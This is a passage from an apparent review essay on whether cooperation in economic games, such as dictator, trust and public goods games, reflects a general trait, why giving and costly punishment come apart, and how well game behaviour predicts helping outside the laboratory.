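People who were more cooperative in the public goods games were also more cooperative in the two-choice dilemmas. Behaviour under one set of payoffs predicted behaviour under a different set just as accurately as under the same set, as we would expect from a general trait. Yet 28% of responses were clear reversals, such as cooperating in the dilemma but contributing little or nothing in the equivalent public goods game. Some of these may be mistakes. The rest must depend on something other than the payoffs,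 such as what people think a "contribution" calls for. Mullett and colleagues compare the trait to risk aversion, which influences many decisions without determining any of them.

### Where dictator giving stands apart

Dictator giving does not always predict cooperation in social dilemmas, where individual and collective interests conflict. Among 915 people in Norway, Reigstad and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.045 between dictator giving and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, which they could not distinguish from zero. The prisoner's dilemma offered only two choices, which reduces correlations, but usually by about a fifth when people split evenly. Unreliable dictator decisions cannot fully explain the result either, because giving in the first dictator game correlated at 0.25 with giving in the second over the same four months. Schroeder, Nettle and McElreath (2015), in *Interactions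 between personality and institutions in cooperative behaviour in humans*, note that Carlsson and colleagues also failed to find a strong correlation between the two games.

A similar gap appears in a review by Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel (2022), *Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior*. In their own earlier experiment, the average correlation between choices in five social dilemmas was 0.31. The five included a commons dilemma, in which players decide how much to take from a shared resource, and the trustor's decision in a trust game. Adding a dictator game and an ultimatum game reduced the average to 0.22. The original five games form 10 pairs and all seven form 21, so the 11 pairs that involved the dictator or ultimatum game must have averaged about 0.14.

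The gap may arise because a dictator's gift transfers money without creating any, whereas cooperation in a social dilemma increases the group's total. Someone who wants to increase total earnings but does not mind inequality would cooperate in the dilemma and keep everything as a dictator. Expectations about the other player may also widen the gap, since they can affect cooperation but not dictator giving. But in the American samples, dictator giving correlated well with public goods contributions, and among the school students it was one of the best measures of the common factor.

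Part of the problem is that researchers ask for too few decisions. In another experiment that Haesevoets and colleagues describe, people played 16 versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different stakes and payoffs. Any two versions correlated at 0.36 on average, only slightly more than the 0.31 for different social dilemmas. If the samples are comparable, most of the inconsistency between social dilemmas is already present within a single game. All 16 decisions together had a reliability of about 0.90. Noise in single decisions could therefore explain many of the modest correlations between games, though it less easily explains the near-zero Norwegian result.

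### Habit or trait

The correlations could also come from habit, because most of these experiments gave people several similar-looking tasks in one sitting. Claessens reports that the New Zealand participants took 22 minutes on average to finish eight games. A player might decide in the first game to give a stranger about half, then do the same in the others to save effort or appear consistent. On average, the New Zealand players contributed 49 points out of 100 and returned 77 out of 150, which would fit such a habit, but averages near half can also result from very different individual choices.

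The punishment decisions are evidence against the crudest version of this objection. If people just chose a favourite point on every scale, those who gave more would also spend more on punishment, and they don't. But the punishment decisions don't rule out a habit of being nice to strangers in experiments, because that habit would not lead anyone to punish.

Peysakhovich and colleagues could answer the objection with data from 345 people who made cooperative decisions an average of 124 days apart. These decisions correlated at 0.36, nearly as strongly as the 0.41 within one session. If people played different games on the two occasions, with the same loadings as before, the trait's correlation with itself over four months would be about 0.88 (0.36/0.41). The trait would be less stable than this if people repeated the same game, because tendencies specific to that game would contribute to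 the 0.36. Either way, a passing mood or a wish to appear consistent within one session can't explain most of the original correlation.

The Norwegian data support the same conclusion. Public goods contributions correlated at 0.24 with sharing in the dictator game four months later, and at 0.22 with dictator giving in the same wave. Sharing in the later dictator game correlated at only 0.12 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although people played both in the same wave. Playing two games in the same wave evidently did little to make people's choices more alike.

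Reigstad and colleagues present two other kinds of evidence for stability. The better evidence is that people's early choices predict their later ones. Norwegians who had given nothing in both the dictator and public goods games in the first wave cooperated about 30% in the second, compared with roughly 50% for those who had given part of their money and 60% for those who had given everything. Americans who had given nothing cooperated 21%. The second kind of evidence is much weaker. Reigstad and colleagues classified 70.8% of responses as highly stable because a person's average cooperation changed by less than about a third of the scale, but two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would be that close about 55% of the time.

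In New Zealand, 631 people repeated the games after eighteen months. Claessens, Sibley and colleagues, in *Cooperative phenotype predicts political ideology eighteen months later*, found that one factor again fitted the four cooperative decisions, and that the decisions were related to it in the same way on both occasions. A person's position on the factor also predicted their later position, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65. This is better evidence that individuals stayed the same, since the factor structure could persist even if people's relative positions changed. The model corrects for random error, so single decisions would be less consistent. Claessens and colleagues also cite evidence that behaviour in individual games correlates over one year and over six. However, Reigstad and colleagues mention a study in Paraguay by Chuang and Schechter, who found games much less stable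 than survey answers.

Consistent results on a retest could reflect a lasting habit that people have only in experiments. Someone who splits money equally whenever a researcher asks may do so again four months or six years later. Ruling this out requires evidence from something other than games, such as the helping experiment and later studies of peer reports and behaviour in the field. Political attitudes also provide a test, although they are opinions rather than actions that require a sacrifice.

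In their first New Zealand study, Claessens and colleagues found that people who scored higher on Social Dominance Orientation, a questionnaire measure of support for inequality and hierarchy between groups, scored lower on the cooperation factor (standardised coefficient −0.24). More cooperative people also showed more support for income redistribution, higher welfare payments and sacrifices for the environment, with effect sizes of 0.11 to 0.15 after controlling for demographics. They seemed more likely to support the Green Party and less likely to support the conservative National Party, but the margin of error for each party included zero. The games were abstract and had no political content, so a habit that applied only to dividing points would not obviously produce these results. In the 2014 data, the cooperation factor also correlated with support for raising taxes to help the less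 well off.

The follow-up allowed Claessens and colleagues to test which came first, cooperation or political attitudes. Among people with the same initial Social Dominance Orientation, those one standard deviation more cooperative scored 0.09 standard deviations lower on it eighteen months later. Initial Social Dominance Orientation did not predict later cooperation. This is consistent with a cooperative disposition influencing political attitudes, but the effect is small and weakened when the researchers controlled for gender or ethnicity. Cooperation also predicted later support for redistribution, but not for the National Party. With only two waves of data, the model cannot fully separate changes within individuals from lasting differences between them. Claessens and colleagues say that doing so requires at least three waves.

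## Why giving and punishing come apart

Punishing someone to enforce a norm counts as unselfish by the same standard as giving, because the punisher gives up money to do it. But a dictator who gives $3 leaves a stranger $3 richer, whereas an observer who spends $1 to take $3 from a greedy dictator leaves both of them poorer, and others benefit only if the dictator treats the next person better. Guala's *Reciprocity* contrasts two theories. According to "strong" reciprocity, punishment that leaves the punisher worse off sustains cooperation even among people who won't meet again. According to "weak" reciprocity, people cooperate because they benefit from long-term relationships, and they deter free-riders at little loss to themselves. If the weak theory describes everyday life better, it is puzzling that people pay to punish anonymous strangers.

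### Reasons to punish

An observer might punish a greedy dictator out of concern for fairness, either to narrow the gap between the players or to discourage greed. Anger could lead to the same choice without any thought for the consequences. So could spite, which does not require the target to have done anything wrong. The observer might also punish for status, since punishers may gain standing and people who put up with bad treatment may lose it. Only a few games can distinguish these motives.

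In the impunity game, a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share while the proposer keeps theirs. Rejecting $2 out of $10 therefore costs the proposer nothing and widens the gap between the players from $6 to $8. Someone who wanted only to penalise unfair proposers or equalise earnings would have no reason to reject. Yet Chierchia and colleagues found that people who rejected offers in this game also tended to punish more in other games, and anger or pride could explain both behaviours.

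*Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) tested for spite in a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Participants observed a trust game in which the trustor had sent everything and the trustee had returned nothing. They could pay to punish the trustee and, from a separate budget, the trustor. About two thirds punished the trustee. A third punished the trustor, who had cheated no one, and almost all of them also punished the trustee. So about half of those who punished the trustee also punished the trustor. The amounts spent on the two punishments correlated at 0.43. A concern for fairness can't easily explain why people punished both players. Spite could explain it, and so could confusion about the task.

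If people rejected unfair offers and repaid kindness out of a single preference for fairness, as theories of strong reciprocity imply, those who do one should tend to do the other. *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity* (Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, 2012) compared people's ultimatum game rejections with their choices in dictator, trust and prisoner's dilemma games. Those who rejected unfair offers were no more generous, trustworthy or cooperative than the others, but they described themselves as more assertive. Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that people reject low offers to avoid accepting an inferior status.

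*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) also found that people who are unusually altruistic outside the laboratory punished unfair offers by rejecting them no more often than a comparison group did. Scores on an altruism questionnaire did predict rejection, but the two groups had similar scores, so the questionnaire may not have measured altruism very well. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues recommend the term "costly punishment" instead of "altruistic punishment".

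Researchers disagree about the role of anger in rejecting unfair offers. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* presents evidence from anonymous versions of the ultimatum game that negative emotions can lead people to reject such offers. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* attributes rejection mainly to preferences, such as wanting bad behaviour punished or earnings more equal. Both could be right, since an angry person may also think that the proposer deserves to lose money. According to *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining*, impatient people are more likely to act out of spite. Chapman and colleagues likewise found that impatience was correlated with punishing both cheats and victims.

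### Wider sets of tasks

The original study of the cooperative phenotype included only three punishment decisions. Chierchia and colleagues gave 198 people in Leipzig a larger set of games. In their final analysis of 12 measures, two factors account for 33% of the variance. Eight measures load on a cooperation factor, at 0.42 to 0.60, including dictator giving, charitable donations and restraint in taking from a shared resource. The other four load on a punishment factor: punishing someone who treated the participant unfairly (0.84), punishing on behalf of a third party (0.74), and rejecting offers in the ultimatum game (0.59) and the impunity game (0.44). No measure loads above 0.15 on the other factor, and the factors are almost uncorrelated. The split appears even within the ultimatum game, where people's offers load on cooperation and their rejections on punishment.

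In *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016) combined games with questionnaires, hypothetical choices and a computer maze in which players could use up their own keys to help someone else. They analysed 14 measures from 187 people and then tested the result on another 142. They reported four independent kinds of unselfishness, which they called altruistic, norm-motivated, strategic and self-reported.

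The altruistic factor is the broadest and includes dictator giving, helping in the maze and donations to charity. The norm-motivated factor is narrower than its name suggests, and "punishment" would be a better name. The two punishment measures load on it at 0.88 and 0.86, but the third measure, the extra help people gave a player who had helped them, loads at only 0.20. This third measure also correlated with punishment at 0.08 or less in both samples. People who return favours are therefore not especially likely to punish, although both behaviours uphold norms.

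The evidence for a strategic factor is weak. One of its two measures is how much more people gave when the recipient could punish them. The other is how much less they helped in the maze when helping was costly. These correlated at 0.24 in the first sample and −0.22 in the second, so they can hardly measure one stable disposition. Böckler and colleagues also calculated the first measure by subtracting dictator giving, which automatically makes generous dictators look less strategic. In a correction to *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, they acknowledged that the model for the second sample contained standardised weights above 1, a sign that the model does not suit the data, and they offered two adjusted versions. The self-reported factor consists of three questionnaires and may partly reflect how people like to describe themselves. The separation of punishment from altruism does not depend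 on either of these factors. The two punishment measures correlated strongly with each other in both samples (0.58 and 0.64). Their correlations with dictator giving ranged from −0.12 to 0.13.

*Econographics* covers more ground, including attitudes to risk, patience and overconfidence. Chapman and colleagues reduced 21 behaviours to six components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. Together they capture 60% of it. Three of the six involve other people:

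| Component | Behaviours that involve other people | Other behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Dictator giving, trust, returning money when trusted a little or a lot | None |
| Impulsivity | Punishing cheats, punishing their victims | Impatience |
| Inequality aversion | Paying to avoid having more than another person, paying to avoid having less | Reluctance to pay for a lottery ticket, and related kinds of caution about risk |

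The remaining components concern overconfidence, a different kind of risk aversion, and dislike of unknown or complicated odds. Generosity and punishment are nearly unrelated to each other, and they also have different correlates. People who did better on reasoning tests scored slightly higher on generosity (a correlation of 0.13) but lower on impulsivity (−0.24). People with more education and income also scored lower on impulsivity. Impatience may explain some of this, but the correlation with reasoning also makes it more plausible that some people punished the victim by mistake.

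Paying to avoid inequality is distinct from both generosity and punishment. If people punished mainly to make earnings more equal, those who disliked having less than others should punish cheats more. But the correlation between that dislike and punishing cheats was only 0.04, although it was 0.22 for punishing the trustor.

### Inducing care and power

Changing one motive and measuring both giving and punishing tests whether they vary separately more directly than correlations do. Before the games, Chierchia and colleagues told one group that they would spend ten minutes with puppies that were training as therapy dogs. They told a second group that a personality test had identified them as leaders and that they would direct a group project and evaluate their subordinates. A control group expected only to read a text aloud. None of these activities took place. Expecting to see the puppies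 made people feel more caring and happier, while expecting to lead made people feel more powerful and more afraid.

| Comparison | Difference in cooperation | Difference in punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Care minus control | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| Power minus control | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Power minus care | −0.24 | 0.36 |

The differences are roughly in standard deviations. Only two are statistically significant: care increased cooperation relative to the control group, and the power group punished more than the care group. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of care on punishment runs from −0.60 to 0.13. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with a single motive that increases cooperation and punishment by similar amounts.

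The results are much weaker evidence that a desire for power causes punishment. The power group did not punish significantly more than the control group, and its difference from the care group only just reached significance. That difference was 0.66 among men and 0.06 among women, although this gap between the sexes could be due to chance. Chierchia and colleagues point out that anger, which they did not induce, might also increase punishment. One stable trait could also still account for lasting differences between people, even if passing moods affect giving and punishing differently. The experiment therefore adds to the correlational evidence but can't replace it.

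### Politeness and compassion

Personality research suggests that giving itself may have more than one source. In the Big Five model of personality, the two aspects of agreeableness are politeness, a tendency to respect others and follow social norms, and compassion, a tendency to care about how others feel. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2017), in *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, measured both in 340 Americans, who each divided money as dictators. Half then watched another dictator divide money and could pay to punish them. The rest could pay to compensate the recipient, who gained three points for each point spent.

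Polite people divided money more fairly in the dictator game (a correlation of 0.20). Compassion correlated with dictator giving at 0.13, but this fell to 0.03 after controlling for politeness. Compassion was more strongly correlated than politeness with the total amount spent on compensating victims (0.27 against 0.11). So some people share fairly when they divide the money but do little for a stranger whom someone else has cheated, and others do the opposite. The correlations are small, with politeness accounting for 4% of the variance in giving and compassion for 7% of the variance in compensation. Neither trait clearly predicted punishment, so these results separate two kinds of generosity but don't explain why people punish.

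Whether giving costs anything also matters. In *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016), 560 people made ordinary dictator decisions and also played a "generosity game", in which their own payoff was fixed at 5 and they chose any payoff from 0 to 10 for their partner. The study also measured "honesty-humility", a trait from a rival model of personality that describes people who are sincere, modest and reluctant to exploit others. This trait correlated with ordinary dictator giving at 0.20 when the money was imaginary and 0.30 when it was real, but its correlations with giving in the generosity game were close to zero. A fair-minded person may think that equal shares are right in both games, and so see no reason to give a partner twice as much as they get themselves. Forgiving and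 patient people gave more in the generosity game when the money was imaginary (a correlation of 0.17), but the correlation was only 0.04 with real money, so the 0.17 may be due to chance or to the use of imaginary money.

Other results from the 2017 study are evidence against separating giving from punishing. Dictator giving correlated at 0.32 with punishment and 0.42 with compensation. Of the 88 people who punished at all, 75 had given at least 40% as dictators. Dictator giving correlated less with third-party punishment in other data, at 0.12 and 0.13 in Böckler and colleagues' two samples and 0.03 in *Econographics*. With 170 people in the 2017 study's punishment game, sampling error alone could put the true value of the 0.32 correlation between roughly 0.18 and 0.45.

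The procedure may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues asked people to divide money and then immediately asked what they would do about someone else's division, so participants may have wanted to be consistent. Böckler and colleagues spread their tasks over five sessions. Zhao and colleagues also excluded the 24% of people who misunderstood the punishment game, and confusion tends to hide real correlations. Giving and punishing are sometimes related, perhaps when both apply the same norm to the same kind of decision, as when someone who has just shared equally judges a dictator who did not.

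### From zero correlation to separate dispositions

The near-zero correlation between giving and punishing suggests that they are separate dispositions. The data from Böckler and colleagues, like the 2014 data, make random error, the most obvious alternative explanation, unlikely. In their first sample, dictator giving and helping in the maze correlated at 0.32, and the two kinds of punishment at 0.58. If one trait explained all four behaviours, a measure of giving or helping should typically correlate with a measure of punishment at √(0.32 × 0.58), or about 0.43. The four correlations averaged −0.07. In the second sample, they averaged about zero instead of the expected 0.42. The two punishment games are very similar, which may inflate the correlation between them, but even if half of the 0.58 came from that similarity, the expected correlation would still be about 0.30.

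*Econographics* adds less on this point than its methods might suggest. Chapman and colleagues measured many behaviours twice to correct correlations for random error, but they measured dictator giving, trust and both kinds of punishment only once. The correction therefore doesn't fully apply to the near-zero correlations between giving and punishing.

Mixed motives are a more serious problem. Suppose a concern for fairness makes people both give more and punish more, while spite makes them give less and punish more. If the two motives are independent, and fairness has a weight of 0.5 on both behaviours while spite has a weight of −0.5 on giving and 0.5 on punishing, the correlation between giving and punishing is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero. Giving and punishing would then share both causes, although the correlation would suggest that they had none in common. Someone's generosity would still be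 evidence of why they punish, since a generous person who punished would probably be acting out of fairness, and a stingy person out of spite.

Spite could lead people to punish the victim, but a concern for fairness should not, so punishment of the victim can serve as a rough measure of spite. If spite hides a link between fair punishment and generosity, then among people equally willing to punish victims, those who punish cheats more should also be more generous. The correlations that Chapman and colleagues report give this idea only slight support. Holding punishment of the victim constant raises the correlation between punishing the cheat and trusting others from 0.07 to about 0.10, but lowers the correlation between punishing the cheat and dictator giving from 0.03 to about 0.01. Because a single decision is a noisy measure of spite, this calculation removes only part of spite's influence,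 and a modest link between giving and fair punishment could remain hidden. People equally keen to do right might also behave differently because they disagree about whether retribution is right.

In most of these studies, how much a person gives barely predicts how much that person will punish. But the studies don't establish that punishment is a single disposition, or that giving and punishing have different causes.

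### How the choice of tasks changes the number of factors

The number of factors also depends on what researchers measure. A factor explains correlations between measures, so detecting one normally requires at least two related measures. If a study had seven giving games and one punishment game, punishment would look like a poor measure of cooperation, and the researchers might well report a single trait. Adding two more punishment games would produce a second factor, even with the same people. Nearly identical measures have an especially strong effect. Chapman and colleagues measured how much trustees returned after receiving the smallest possible transfer and after receiving the largest, and these amounts correlated at 0.86. When they allowed eight components instead of six, generosity split in two, with the two amounts returned on one component and trust and dictator giving on the other.

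Removing a task from an analysis can change the number of components, just as adding one can. In an analysis of only the eight social behaviours in *Econographics*, generosity, punishment and inequality aversion form three components. Without the measure of how much people dislike having more than others, there are only two, and dislike of having less falls in the same component as punishment. This doesn't mean that Americans have one fewer disposition, since only the set of measures changed.

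Chierchia and colleagues began with 15 measures and dropped three. One, a stag hunt, was only weakly related to either factor. The other two were related to the factors differently depending on which motive the researchers had induced. These were an "entry game", which rewards a risky choice only if the other player avoids it, and a "money burning" game, in which people can pay to reduce others' earnings. The money burning game was the study's most direct test of spite, so without it the final analysis gives little evidence of how much of the punishment factor is spite. The number of factors was also partly a choice, since three of six standard rules supported keeping two and the other three supported keeping three. Chierchia and colleagues kept two because a third explained only another 5% of the variance and because earlier studies had focused on two. Since they relied partly on earlier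 studies, their agreement with the original study is less independent than it looks.

Omitting compensation is the clearest example of how a missing task could mislead researchers. Like punishment, compensation is a costly response to somebody else's unfairness. If punishment is the only such response in a study, researchers can easily mistake a punishment factor for a general willingness to enforce norms. Zhao and colleagues found that compensation was more closely related to dictator giving than punishment was, but each participant played only one of the third-party games, so the study could not measure how compensation and punishment are related. A study with several measures of each could test whether people who respond to unfairness against others share a disposition or divide into those who compensate victims and those who punish offenders.

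Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing tasks based on a theory of the situations in which people can be unselfish, instead of using whichever games are popular. Popov and Thielmann (2024) move in this direction in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, where they classify economic games by the tendencies each one lets people express and analyse them with a bifactor model. The number of factors would still depend on the theory, but other researchers could see which situations it covers and add any that are missing.

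## Whether the trait shows outside the games

Psychologists studied whether people are consistently honest or helpful long before economists devised these games. In *Studies in the Nature of Character*, published from 1928 to 1930, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested roughly 11,000 American schoolchildren. To test honesty, they let children mark their own tests, which gave them a chance to change answers, and handed out puzzle boxes containing coins that a child could pocket. To test helpfulness, they gave children full pencil cases and invited them to share the contents with children who had none. Two tests of honesty typically correlated at only about 0.2, and so did two tests of helpfulness. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn particular habits for particular situations, not a general trait of honesty or service.

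In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel extended this conclusion to personality in general, arguing that behaviour in one situation rarely correlates above 0.3 with behaviour in another. The philosopher John Doris concluded from such evidence in *Lack of Character* (2002) that most people lack broad virtues such as honesty and compassion, although they may have "local" ones, such as honesty in exams. If this view, called situationism, is right, the general cooperative trait could be just a local readiness to share a researcher's money with anonymous strangers.

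### Single acts and averages

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that Mischel's evidence came mostly from single acts. Epstein had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. One day's records predicted another day's poorly, but averages over many days correlated strongly with averages over other days. Haesevoets and colleagues describe a similar pattern in intelligence testing, where single questions on one well-known test correlate with each other at about 0.15, groups of four or five questions at 0.30 to 0.40, and the two main halves at around 0.80.

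By the formula for the reliability of an average, if any two acts correlate at 0.2, the average of 20 acts should correlate at about 0.83 with the average of another 20. Hartshorne and May's own data show the same effect of averaging. Rushton, Brainerd and Pressley pointed out in 1983 that the five tests of helpfulness, once combined, correlated at 0.61 with children's reputations among their teachers and classmates.

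The calculation assumes that all the acts are equally related, but they may not be. Suppose two acts correlate at 0.5 if they occur in the same kind of situation but at 0.1 if they don't. The average of 20 acts in one situation then correlates at only 0.19 with the average of 20 acts in another, and adding more acts from those situations can't raise the correlation above 0.2. Mischel and Philip Peake made a similar objection in 1982, arguing that Epstein had shown that people are consistent over time, but not from one kind of situation to another. Still, averages of one act from each of 20 different situations would correlate at 0.69 with averages from 20 others. So a broad trait can exist and be worth measuring, even though it predicts little about what anyone will do in a given situation.

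These figures can be used to tell weak measurement from a narrow trait. If measurement error is the problem, adding more decisions of the same kind should predict other behaviour much better. If the trait is narrow, adding them will improve the predictions a little and then make no further difference.

### Games and the reports of friends

Cooperation in the 2014 games predicted help in a separate task and how strongly people endorsed cooperative values. But as McAuliffe and colleagues point out, it did not predict how often people said they had helped others. They set out to test whether better measurement would reveal a connection.

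The participants were 276 people recruited in Miami, most of them students. Each made six decisions as a dictator, six as a trustor and six as a trustee, with sums of up to $1 and a different anonymous person every time. They then rated their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness. The altruism questionnaire asked how often they had done things like volunteering for a charity or helping an acquaintance move house. They also watched videos from three charities and could donate what they had earned in the games. Later, 587 friends, relatives and partners, about two per participant on average, answered the same questionnaires about the participants.

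With six decisions per game, the reliabilities were between 0.91 and 0.95, and the statistical models removed most of the remaining measurement error. Even so, each game was a poor predictor of the quality it is supposed to measure. Dictator giving correlated at 0.04 with self-reported altruism and 0.03 with altruism as reported by others. Trustors' transfers correlated at 0.10 or less with either report of trust. Trustees' returns had a higher correlation, about 0.2, but only with other people's reports of trustworthiness. Donations to the charities correlated with every game and every questionnaire, at 0.14 to 0.44.

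McAuliffe and colleagues then looked for a factor common to the games. A single factor for all 18 decisions fitted badly, scoring 0.163 on a standard index of misfit where values below about 0.06 usually count as good. A model with three factors, one for each role, scored 0.034, and the factors correlated with one another at 0.53 to 0.63. People who gave more as dictators therefore tended to trust more and return more, but some of the variation between people was specific to each role.

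They isolated the common part with a version of the bifactor model in which one game serves as the standard for the others. They chose trustees' returns because reciprocity, equality and fairness are all reasons to pay a trustor back. In the model, returns depended only on the general factor, while dictator giving and trust each also had a specific factor. The choice matters because the model would have fitted equally well with either of the other games as the standard. Since returns had no specific factor, the "general" factor included anything peculiar to being a trustee.

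That factor predicted questionnaire answers better than the separate games had, and the specific factors added nothing. The table shows how the factor correlated with the questionnaires, both originally and when 200 of the participants came back to play again.

| Quality | First session, self-report | First session, others' reports | Second session, self-report | Second session, others' reports |
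|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

All the correlations from the first session are statistically significant except the 0.14. They are modest, but the reports from friends and relatives are hard to dismiss. Someone who wants to look good might share money in a laboratory and exaggerate on a questionnaire, but that wouldn't affect what a friend writes weeks later. The strongest correlation is with trustworthiness, which returning money is meant to measure, so part of that correlation may come from a narrower disposition than the factor's name implies.

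### What changed when people played again

The second session took place at least a week after the first. Only one correlation from it was still significant, the 0.24 between the general factor and others' reports of trustworthiness. That result is fragile, because it fell to 0.08 when McAuliffe and colleagues added the specific factors, while the factor specific to dictator giving correlated with reported trustworthiness at 0.32. People's play was still related to their reputation, but no longer clearly through the general factor.

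McAuliffe's explanation, given in the European Journal of Personality's *A conversation with William McAuliffe*, is that newcomers treat the games like ordinary life, where generosity earns gratitude and meanness has consequences. Once paid, they realise that nobody was grateful or angry, and their later choices reflect the unusual incentives of the laboratory more than their everyday habits. Average behaviour fits this account. Dictators' gifts fell from 36% of the money to 29%, trustees' returns from 42% to 36%, and donations from 54% of earnings to 38%. Trustors, who might reasonably still hope for a profit, sent about half both times. If the account is correct, experienced players are a poor choice for studying everyday cooperation. This is a problem for research on Mechanical Turk, where many people have taken part in hundreds of studies.

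Less may also have changed than the significance tests suggest. The correlation with others' reports of altruism fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but it was no longer significant because fewer people took part. The correlation with self-reported trustworthiness rose slightly. Trust is the clear exception. Its correlation with self-reports fell from 0.21 to zero, a drop that McAuliffe and colleagues found too large to attribute to chance.

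Two other readings fit the data less well. Behaviour in each task correlated at 0.60 to 0.71 between sessions, which is evidence against the reading that people's choices in these games are not stable at all. The other reading is that a passing mood affected both the games and the questionnaires on the first day. This could explain the self-reports, but friends and relatives answered only after the participant's last session.

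### Requests for help outside the laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared people's choices in games with their observed behaviour when they didn't know that anyone was studying them. They brought 363 people to a laboratory in London on three days of the same week. On the first day, participants filled in the altruism questionnaire later used in Miami. On the second, they played seven one-off games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests to each person.

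| Request | People | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Help carry two boxes downstairs | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% |

Pairing eight decisions from the games with six measures of behaviour outside them (the five requests, plus all the donations pooled) gave 48 correlations. Only one was significant, fewer than the two or three that chance would usually produce. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published article, reports one significant correlation in 40, and none after correcting for the number of tests. The results were slightly better for the questionnaire, with which three of the eight decisions correlated significantly, though all three correlations were below 0.2.

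The experiment is less conclusive than the count suggests, because each request reached so few people. In a group of 50, a true correlation of 0.14 would be significant only about one time in six, and one of 0.3 slightly more than half the time. Almost everyone agreed to carry the boxes, which left little variation to predict. The pooled donations are more informative because they cover about 180 people, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.2 about three times in four. None of the games predicted them significantly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a strong connection between any one game and any one good deed, but not against a weak one.

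Earlier research suggests that behaviour in the games is weakly related to behaviour in the field. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list seven studies in which a game matched behaviour in the field, five in which it did not, and fourteen with mixed results. The published version of their paper, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), includes a meta-analysis of such studies. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.14, and that 39.7% of the reported correlations were significant. The true average may be lower, because studies that find a match are easier to publish than studies that don't.

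*Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour* (Harrison and El Mouden, 2011) notes that Brazilian fishermen who contributed more in a public goods game used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape and breed. Among Indian villagers, however, it notes that contributions in a similar game did not predict who would exploit a valuable public good.

It is hard to say which of these results should count, because nobody has specified what the games ought to predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, note that researchers can excuse a failed prediction by saying the game was never about that behaviour, and can find an analogy to justify almost any success. They reviewed 52 articles in leading economics journals and found 34 that connected their games to a field setting. Of these 34, 32% mentioned household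 and social life, the most common setting, followed by political and social issues. Only 21% mentioned charity, although researchers often use it in actual tests.

### Making the game more like the field

Wang and Navarro-Martinez changed a laboratory game in steps until it resembled one behaviour in the field. A few days after playing, students crossed a university square where a woman with a bucket asked them to donate to a charity. Their giving in the ordinary dictator game, where they divided €5 with another student, correlated at 0.21 with these donations. Replacing the student with a charity made no real difference. When a new group of participants had to earn the €5 by typing strings of characters, the correlation rose by 0.40. In the last version, an assistant with a bucket stood at the laboratory door and asked for the money in person, and the correlation reached 0.65.

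The researchers also looked at a different kind of generosity. Weeks later, the students received an email about volunteering, and the researchers recorded how far they followed the links. None of the realistic games predicted this better than the ordinary one. The changes mostly gave the researchers a good measure of how someone responds to a person collecting donations with a bucket.

Donations at two bucket collections, days apart, could not have correlated at 0.65 if individual donations were mostly random. So unreliable donations can't be the main reason that the ordinary dictator game correlated with them at only 0.21. If the game has a reliability of 0.6 and the donations have a reliability of 0.65, correcting for error raises the correlation to about 0.34. On this estimate, most of the gap between 0.21 and 0.65 comes from differences between the situations, though the estimate is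 rough because the 0.21 is based on only about 100 people.

Averaging across several acts can strengthen the correlation between games and everyday behaviour when the acts are more varied. In one experiment that Haesevoets and colleagues review, people played eight versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, and reported everyday behaviour such as giving blood, volunteering and commuting. Single decisions in the prisoner's dilemma correlated with single everyday behaviours at 0.11 on average. Averaging the eight decisions raised this to 0.17, and averaging the everyday behaviours as well raised it to 0.28. The correlation for the public goods game also reached 0.28, though most of the increase came from averaging the everyday behaviours. For the commons dilemma, the correlation never exceeded 0.12.

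Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) came closer to Epstein's method in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*. They tracked people's helpful acts for 14 days and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly but predicted the total number of acts much better, and the predictions improved further as the researchers combined more rounds.

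### Helping, punishing and speaking up

A trait that covers all unselfish behaviour should also connect punishment in games with punishment in life. *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this. It combined 22 studies of Germans and Americans, in which 5,806 people answered a questionnaire about helping others, punishing people who take advantage of a group, and "moral courage", which means openly opposing powerful people who act wrongly. In six of the studies, 1,843 people also played games.

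A dictator game measured helping. Punishment was measured by whether players paid to fine a free-rider in a public goods game and whether they rejected offers in an ultimatum game. In the test of moral courage, participants watched a powerful player keep a large sum, take money from others and exclude some of them from payment. Three other players stayed silent, while participants could send a protest message that everyone would see, at the risk of being excluded too.

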